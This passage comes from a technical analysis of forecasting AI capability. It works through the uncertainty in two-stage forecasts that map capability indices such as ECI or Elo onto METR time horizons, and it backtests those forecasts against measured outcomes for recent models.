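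Later predictions suggest that a scatter of 0.5 is not too pessimistic. Epoch AI used its index to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*. METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 0.62 higher on the log scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used a mapping fitted to horizons at 80% success and predicted 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 0.57 lower. The follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, notes that METR had tested an earlier version of the model, so part of that gap may be a real difference between versions.

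The follow-up also shows that proxy scores can change after the forecast is made. Anthropic had recalculated its index using 11 evaluations instead of 25. With the new scores, the predicted horizons for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 15–18%, although neither model had changed.

Some of the scatter comes from error in measuring the target. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11.2 times the lower end, so the estimate for a model METR had just tested was about as uncertain as the published forecast for the best model three years ahead. Forecasters should specify whether they are predicting METR's published estimate or the model's actual ability, because an interval for the published estimate has to include METR's measurement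 error.

The starting score is uncertain too. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At 4.5 points per doubling, the horizons at the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 2.9. Starting from the trend line instead of the newest model's score reduces this error because the line averages over many models.

The choice of benchmarks adds uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64, a range about as wide as the trend's own interval. If the two sources of error were unrelated, including both would raise the overall factor from 9.7 to about 13. Noisy scores contribute to both, so the two probably overlap and 13 is likely too high.

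### Curved mappings and threshold dates

For a curved mapping g, we can approximate the variance by replacing β̂ with the slope of g at the forecast point. This works only if g is nearly straight over the range of likely proxy values.

The average forecast is higher than the median. The time horizon is an exponential function of the capability score, so overestimating the score adds more hours than underestimating it by the same amount removes. The median horizon for October 2028 is 33 working weeks. With the assumed standard deviation of 1.16, the average is exp(1.16²/2), or 1.96, times the median, which is 65 working weeks. The median is usually the better figure to publish, because a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average.

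On a benchmark with a ceiling, a large error in the proxy may barely change the forecast score. Suppose the score follows the logistic curve σ(z), and the forecast for z has a standard error of 1. If the central value of z is 0, the 95% interval for the score runs from 12% to 88%. If the central value is 4, the interval runs only from 88.5% to 99.7%, although we know no more about the proxy. The narrow interval also depends on the ceiling being 100%. If faulty questions put the ceiling at 90%, the central forecast would be 88.4%, just outside the interval.

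The forecast date for crossing a threshold has a long late tail because the forecaster divides the remaining distance by an uncertain growth rate. Under the mapping of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has a horizon of about three hours, and the natural logarithm of the frontier horizon grows by 2.03 a year. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, is 6.5 log units away. Combining the published error in the trend with the assumed error in the mapping's slope gives a 95% interval of 1.48 to 2.58 for the growth rate.

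| Growth in log horizon per year | Fast end | Central forecast | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 ± 0.55 | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.68 ± 0.55 | 5.3 years | 9.6 years | 53 years |

In the first row, the threshold could arrive eight months early or more than a year late. The second row assumes a third of the growth rate with the same absolute uncertainty, which moves the slow end of the interval from 4.4 years to 53. If the growth rate could be zero or negative, the threshold might never be reached, so there is no meaningful average date.

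It is often easier to calculate the probability of having crossed the threshold by a given date. For the best system to date, whose horizon can't fall, this is the probability that the forecast horizon for that date exceeds the threshold. A forecaster who simulates possible futures should count the ones that never cross, because dropping them would make the median date too early.

### Simulating both stages together

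An interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast assumes that the forecast error is normally distributed. But the error includes the product uv, which isn't normal even when u and v are. The product is usually close to zero but exceeds three standard deviations about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a normal variable. McCullough's *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) shows that the usual theory therefore fails even if the proxy forecasts are jointly normal. The problem is minor in the examples above, where the product contributes less than 1% of the variance, but it becomes serious when the slope is poorly known. If the slope's standard error is half the slope, the product adds a quarter as much variance as the proxy term.

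McCullough's alternative is a bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on many artificial samples drawn from the original data. In his simulations, the bootstrap intervals could achieve approximately their stated coverage. For a two-stage forecast, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Draw models at random from the data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Use the same draw for both stages, so that errors from shared data carry through. Draw whole model families together, because their errors are related.
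2. Recalculate the capability scores from the drawn models' benchmark results. If those results are unavailable, draw each score from its published interval.
3. Fit the trend to the frontier models in the sample, extend it to the target date, and add a random deviation of the size found around past trends.
4. Choose a curve for the mapping at random from a list with stated weights, and fit it to the shared cases in the sample.
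5. Convert the proxy value with that curve and add a random residual from the fit.
6. Repeat this several thousand times and report the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles.

The third step is awkward when there are few models. A sample drawn with replacement from 13 frontier models leaves out about a third of them on average, and removing a record-holder can change which other models count as frontier. The forecaster can instead keep all 13 and shuffle their deviations from the trend line.

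The fourth step matters because every interval so far assumes the mapping's shape is known. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the usual intervals can be correct in large samples even when the true relation isn't a straight line, as long as future proxy values come from the same distribution as the old ones. A forecast at a score of 4.3 violates this condition if the mapping's data end at 2.65.

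Suppose the list contains only two curves, the straight line of Ho and colleagues and a version whose slope halves above GPT-5's score. If we keep the standard deviation of 1.16 for both, the results for October 2028 are:

| Weight on the curve that bends | 2.5th percentile | Median | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 working weeks | 33 | 320 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 28 | 310 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 7 | 220 |

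Giving the bend a weight of only 10% cuts the lower limit to about a fifth. We can't determine from the original data whether 10% or 50% is right, so the forecaster has to choose the weight by judgement and should state it in the published forecast.

### Assumptions that no interval covers

A statistical interval describes how much an estimate would vary between samples of the same kind, so it narrows with more data. If the mapping is unidentified, the interval narrows around the answer implied by the forecaster's assumption, whatever that assumption is.

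In the earlier example, compute growth halves and the forecaster wants to know how much the time horizon will grow in three years. Suppose sampling error gives the yearly growth rate a standard error of 0.1 doublings, which a hundred times as much data would reduce to 0.01.

| Assumption about the mapping | Growth in three years | 95% interval | With 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date matters only through compute | 5.9-fold | 3.9 to 8.9 | 5.7 to 6.2 |
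| Other causes add 0.735 doublings a year | 12.7-fold | 8.5 to 19 | 12.2 to 13.2 |
| Compute is uninformative once we know the date | 35-fold | 23 to 53 | 34 to 36 |

The extra data makes each interval very narrow but leaves the three answers unchanged. A forecaster who published only the first row would seem to have an extremely precise forecast, even if the third row were correct.

The bootstrap has the same limitation. We can weight the three assumptions and mix them in the bootstrap, but new data of the same kind would never change those weights.

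The forecaster should therefore publish a separate interval for each assumption. The combined range, here 3.9- to 53-fold, can go beside them with its own explanation. It will contain the true growth at least 95% of the time if one of the listed assumptions is correct and the sampling errors are estimated correctly. Values near the middle of the range are not necessarily more likely than values near the ends, and the 95% coverage is not guaranteed if the correct assumption is missing from the list.

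For October 2028, the same approach would give 3.4 to 320 working weeks if the straight line continues, and 0.2 to 15 weeks if its slope halves above GPT-5's score. Press coverage of METR's measurements puts the best models at about a working week by November 2026. If the old and new task suites are comparable, this figure already rules out the lower part of the second interval.

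## Checking two-stage forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters can learn which of their assumptions to trust by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. In a backtest, they pick a past date, such as early 2024, make the forecast using only data available then, and compare it with the known outcome.

In a fair backtest, both stages of a forecast made from a past date use only data available by that date. This rules out today's capability scores for older models, because later results have shifted them. The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the mapping before seeing the outcome. The two-stage forecast should then be compared with a one-step forecast that extends the target's own trend using the same data, since a two-stage forecast can be quite accurate and still be the worse of the two.

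### Six routes to a benchmark score

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues is the most direct comparison of the two designs. They predicted the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Starting from either training compute or release date, they predicted each score either directly or by first predicting the model's Elo rating or the first principal component of its scores on the other benchmarks. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models.

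The backtest used four groups of models, sorted by date and about equal in size. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two groups and used to predict the third, and so on. The benchmark being predicted was left out of the principal component, so that the proxy didn't contain the target. Errors were counted only for frontier models, meaning those that no model with an earlier date (or less compute) had beaten.

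The table gives root-mean-square errors, where 0.10 is a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |

Either proxy reduced the error by a quarter to a third when the forecast started from release date. When it started from compute, the principal component helped slightly, but Elo made the forecast much worse.

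Most of the error in the Elo forecasts probably came from predicting Elo from compute, rather than from mapping Elo to benchmark scores. When Pimpale and colleagues tested the mappings alone, on all models, Elo had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.068 for the principal component, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. A straight line from compute to Elo had an R² above 0.91 on the frontier models, but again the good fit did not hold for later models.

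The reason may be that developers became much better at training models to chat, which users reward when they vote on answers. In the paper's data, Dolly v2 has an Elo rating of 822, while Gemma 2 2B, released about a year later, has 1,140, although the two used about the same training compute, judging by their parameters and training text. A line from compute to Elo fitted to 2023 models doesn't account for such a change, while a line from release date to Elo does as long as the change continues at a steady pace. Benchmark scores depend less on chat training, so the principal component was a safer proxy when starting from compute.

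These results rest on very few models. On MMLU-Pro, only nine models in the published data count as frontier models by date. Five of them are in the first group, which none of the forecasts covered, leaving four to test the forecasts. If the other benchmarks are similar, each figure in the table summarises about two dozen errors. Even if those errors were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 14% of its value, and they aren't independent, because the same few models appear on every benchmark. The difference between 0.119 and 0.105 could easily be due to chance, though the 0.197 is harder to explain that way.

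Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% on hard mathematics problems, and its predecessor at 38%. Such errors matter more for two-stage forecasts because the mapping is fitted to all models, whereas implausibly low scores don't affect a one-step fit to the frontier.

The backtest provides even less evidence about long forecasts, because its models all came out between March 2023 and September 2024 and some test periods lasted only two months. It also included only models with public weights, which left out the best models of the time, from OpenAI and Anthropic.

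### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then used it to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks). The principal component had done better in the backtest, but the researchers used Elo because many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component.

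An agent's score depends heavily on its setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple agent, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages, and 62% with its best public setup. The paper therefore made separate forecasts for simple and strong setups, except on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score in the data, simple setup | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, strong setup |
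|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 20% | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.51 | 0.73 | No forecast |

These forecasts took the mapping far beyond its data. In the agent data, seven models set a new Elo record when they came out, five of them between late June and the end of 2024. A straight line through the seven reaches a rating of about 1,400 in January 2026, 65 points above the highest rating in the data. At that rating, the simple-setup curve for SWE-bench predicts a score of 54%, although the highest score in its data was 34%.

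One of the highest SWE-bench Verified scores published before January 2026 was the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. This is 6 points below the 87% forecast for strong setups and 27 points above the 54% forecast for simple setups. Anthropic used its own setup, which doesn't exactly match either forecast's conditions. Counting any score between 54% and 87% as a success would be a weak test because the range is so wide. The result suggests that the strong-setup forecast was slightly too high and the simple-setup forecast was probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

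They also predicted that a strong setup would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, scored 93.9%. Missing by about a month is impressive for a forecast made more than a year earlier.

It is weaker evidence about the method because the benchmark was faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but never matched what the faulty tests expect would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues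 had assumed a ceiling of 100%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would help them pass the faulty tests. A score above 90% may therefore partly reflect memory, which the mapping from Elo was never meant to predict.

Cybench is a less precise test. Its published scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 tasks, so if the true success rate were 55%, the score from one run would have a standard error of about 8 points. One run could hardly distinguish the simple-setup forecast of 55% from the strong-setup forecast of 66%.

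For RE-Bench, the nearest evidence is the set of success rates on individual tasks in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). On four of the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) between 86% and 100%. These rates can't be converted into the forecasting paper's scores, but the jump suggests that performance around January 2026 depended a lot on which model was tested. The forecast that agents would match experts around December 2026 had an interval from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

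### Predicted and measured time horizons

Forecasts of time horizons from capability indices can be checked more directly, because METR publishes its measurements with intervals. Most of these forecasts test only the mapping, because the forecaster already has the new model's index score and uses it to predict METR's measurement.

| Model and success rate | Proxy | Predicted | METR's estimate | METR suite | 95% interval |
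|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | ECI | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.0 | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | ECI | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.1 | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% | Anthropic's index | 40.3 hours | Above 16 hours | 1.1 | Beyond reliable range |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | Anthropic's index | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.1 | – |

The prediction for Opus 4.5 is inside the interval from the old suite and just outside the one from the new suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the new interval is narrower because the new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The prediction missed by one standard deviation of METR's measurement error on the old suite and by almost two on the new one. The old suite is the fairer test if the mapping was fitted to horizons from that suite.

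Comparing forecasts with outcomes can be informative even though METR's intervals are wide, which critics sometimes argue makes such comparisons meaningless. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although it describes Sonnet as obviously more capable. The intervals include the luck of which tasks are in the suite, but all models face mostly the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain many easy long tasks, every strong model's horizon will be too long, and so will the horizons used to fit the mapping. Part of the error therefore cancels, so a prediction that lands inside a wide interval is not necessarily a good one.

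Epoch AI also predicted time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons from a different set of tasks made up of unusual machine-learning problems, has the opposite order, with GPT-5.2 at 30.6 hours and Gemini 3 Pro at 22.3. The intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence against the predicted order.

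An earlier Google model also had a shorter horizon than its index score predicted. METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *tdko's Shortform* described as far worse than o3. Epoch AI puts the March version 2.4 ECI points below o3, which had a 94-minute horizon on METR's old suite. At 4.5 points per doubling, Gemini's horizon should have been about 65 minutes. If a developer's models regularly do worse on METR's tasks than on other benchmarks, the mapping's errors are correlated across that developer's models, and a forecast for the frontier depends on which company will be leading.

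Predictions from an index can also change without any new measurement of the target. In February 2026, a forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI and estimated horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus came out well ahead, largely because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and adding its many benchmark results to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder, which moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus. A month later, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured. The extra data had made the ranking wrong, even though it presumably improved the estimates of benchmark difficulty.

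Anthropic's recalculated index also lowered the 80% prediction for Mythos Preview to 4.6 hours. That is closer to METR's result of 3.1 hours, but METR had already published that result, so the original prediction is the one to score. The comparison is still imperfect because METR tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic launched. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. A similar gap in software skills could explain much of the miss, but nobody can confirm this until METR publishes a result for the launched version.

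### The ceiling on METR's measurements

METR's suite can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, so a result above that can't show that a prediction of 40.3 hours was too high. Such a result would refute a prediction of 8 hours but is equally consistent with 20, 40 and 100. When it made the 40.3-hour prediction, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* warned that the longest task in the suite would take a person 30 hours and that very few would take more than 16. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

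The measurements become less certain well before they reach that limit. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. By METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models' horizons look too long. METR's rough correction reduced those horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

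A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon by hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, and almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because the model is generally strong at optimisation problems.

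Short tasks affect the result as well, because METR fits one logistic curve to success rates on tasks of every length:

success rate = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model fails a few trivial tasks, the fitted β is smaller, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

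Forecasters can avoid the ceiling by predicting the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The two predictions for Mythos Preview imply that its 50% horizon is 7.3 times its 80% horizon. If the version METR tested had the same ratio, its 50% horizon would be about 23 hours, which is too long to measure.

But the 80% horizon depends on the curve used to estimate it. METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve could double the 80% horizon for recent models, while they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* considers 80% horizons largely a product of the analyst's prior assumptions. Doubling METR's 3.1-hour estimate for Mythos Preview would give 6.2 hours, above the predicted 5.5. The forecast still missed, because the mapping was fitted to horizons from METR's usual curve and the prediction was for another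 such horizon. But the shape of that curve may partly explain the miss.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original study, says that many people overstate the precision of time horizon measurements. Forecasters therefore have reason to score predictions over many models instead of treating one hit or miss as decisive.

### One step or two for February 2026

The table uses published numbers for a small comparison of one-step and two-stage forecasts of time horizons. The forecasts run from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Opus 4.6, released half a year later. Both one-step forecasts start from METR's original estimate for GPT-5, 138 minutes. One uses the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the other the 109-day doubling time since 2024 on METR's old suite. The two-stage forecast uses the trend and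 mapping of Ho and colleagues, which imply a horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5 and growth by a factor of 7.6 each year.

| Method | Forecast for February 2026 | METR's 12 hours divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One step, trend since 2019 | 4.4 hours | 2.7 |
| One step, trend since 2024 | 7.3 hours | 1.6 |
| Two stages | 8.3 hours | 1.4 |

The two-stage forecast comes closest only because the mapping gave GPT-5 a longer starting horizon. It predicted slower growth than the one-step forecast from the recent trend, 2.8-fold in six months compared with 3.2-fold. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes using its new suite, so the mapping's figure may have been the better estimate, though this could also be luck.

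The ranking of the forecasts also depends on how the horizon is measured. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7.2 hours, and the one-step forecast from the recent trend is almost exactly right. If the one-step forecast started from the new suite's estimate for GPT-5 and used that suite's faster doubling time of 89 days, it would be 14.8 hours, slightly closer to 12 hours in relative terms than the two-stage forecast. But METR published those numbers only a week or so before Opus 4.6 came out, so a forecaster in August couldn't have used them.

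In this example, the period chosen for the trend mattered more than the number of stages. Two one-step forecasts from the same starting point differ by a factor of 1.7, while the better one is within 15% of the two-stage forecast. We would need many more models, with predictions recorded in advance, to tell whether one-step or two-stage forecasts of time horizons are more accurate.

### Have horizons followed compute since November 2025?

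Until about 2028, the compute-based forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker roughly follows the old trend, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

In November 2025, the month the paper appeared, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and described the result as on-trend. At the old pace, the horizon would reach 12 hours in about February 2027, but Opus 4.6 reached it a year earlier. The old pace gives about 9 hours for November 2026, while the best models are at about a working week, according to press coverage of METR's newer measurements. The new tasks could explain some of this gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a more than fourfold difference.

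However, Anthropic's models set the later records, and the forecast relies only on OpenAI data. A fair test would have to compare OpenAI's horizons with its research compute over the same months.

If the faster growth is general, the forecasting rule does not account for it. Under the rule, going from 2.7 hours to 40 in a year would take about 15-fold growth in compute, but the spending plans imply less than 3-fold growth between 2026 and 2027. In that case, better methods must have contributed more than the rule allows, perhaps because AI systems are speeding up research.

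The faster pace might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or 10-fold growth a year, and includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. That would fit Kokotajlo's suspicion that expanding reinforcement learning caused a temporary speed-up. If so, the compute-based forecast could be wrong for a few years and still have the right long-run growth rate.

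The ECI's acceleration in 2024 may not be independent confirmation of the one in METR's horizons. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that a common measurement artefact could produce both accelerations, since people choose and design benchmarks partly in response to what models can do. The objection is fair, and it applies to any test in which the proxy and the target come from similar tasks. Such an artefact explains less of the growth since November 2025, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were tested on the same METR suite and their horizons differ by a factor of 3.4. On the WeirdML tasks, the two models differ by a factor of 2.6, which implies slower growth, but still faster than doubling every seven months.

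None of these measurements shows what a compute slowdown would do, because OpenAI's compute grew quickly throughout the period. A test would need a developer whose compute growth dropped sharply while evaluators kept measuring its models on a suite that still included tasks too hard for them.
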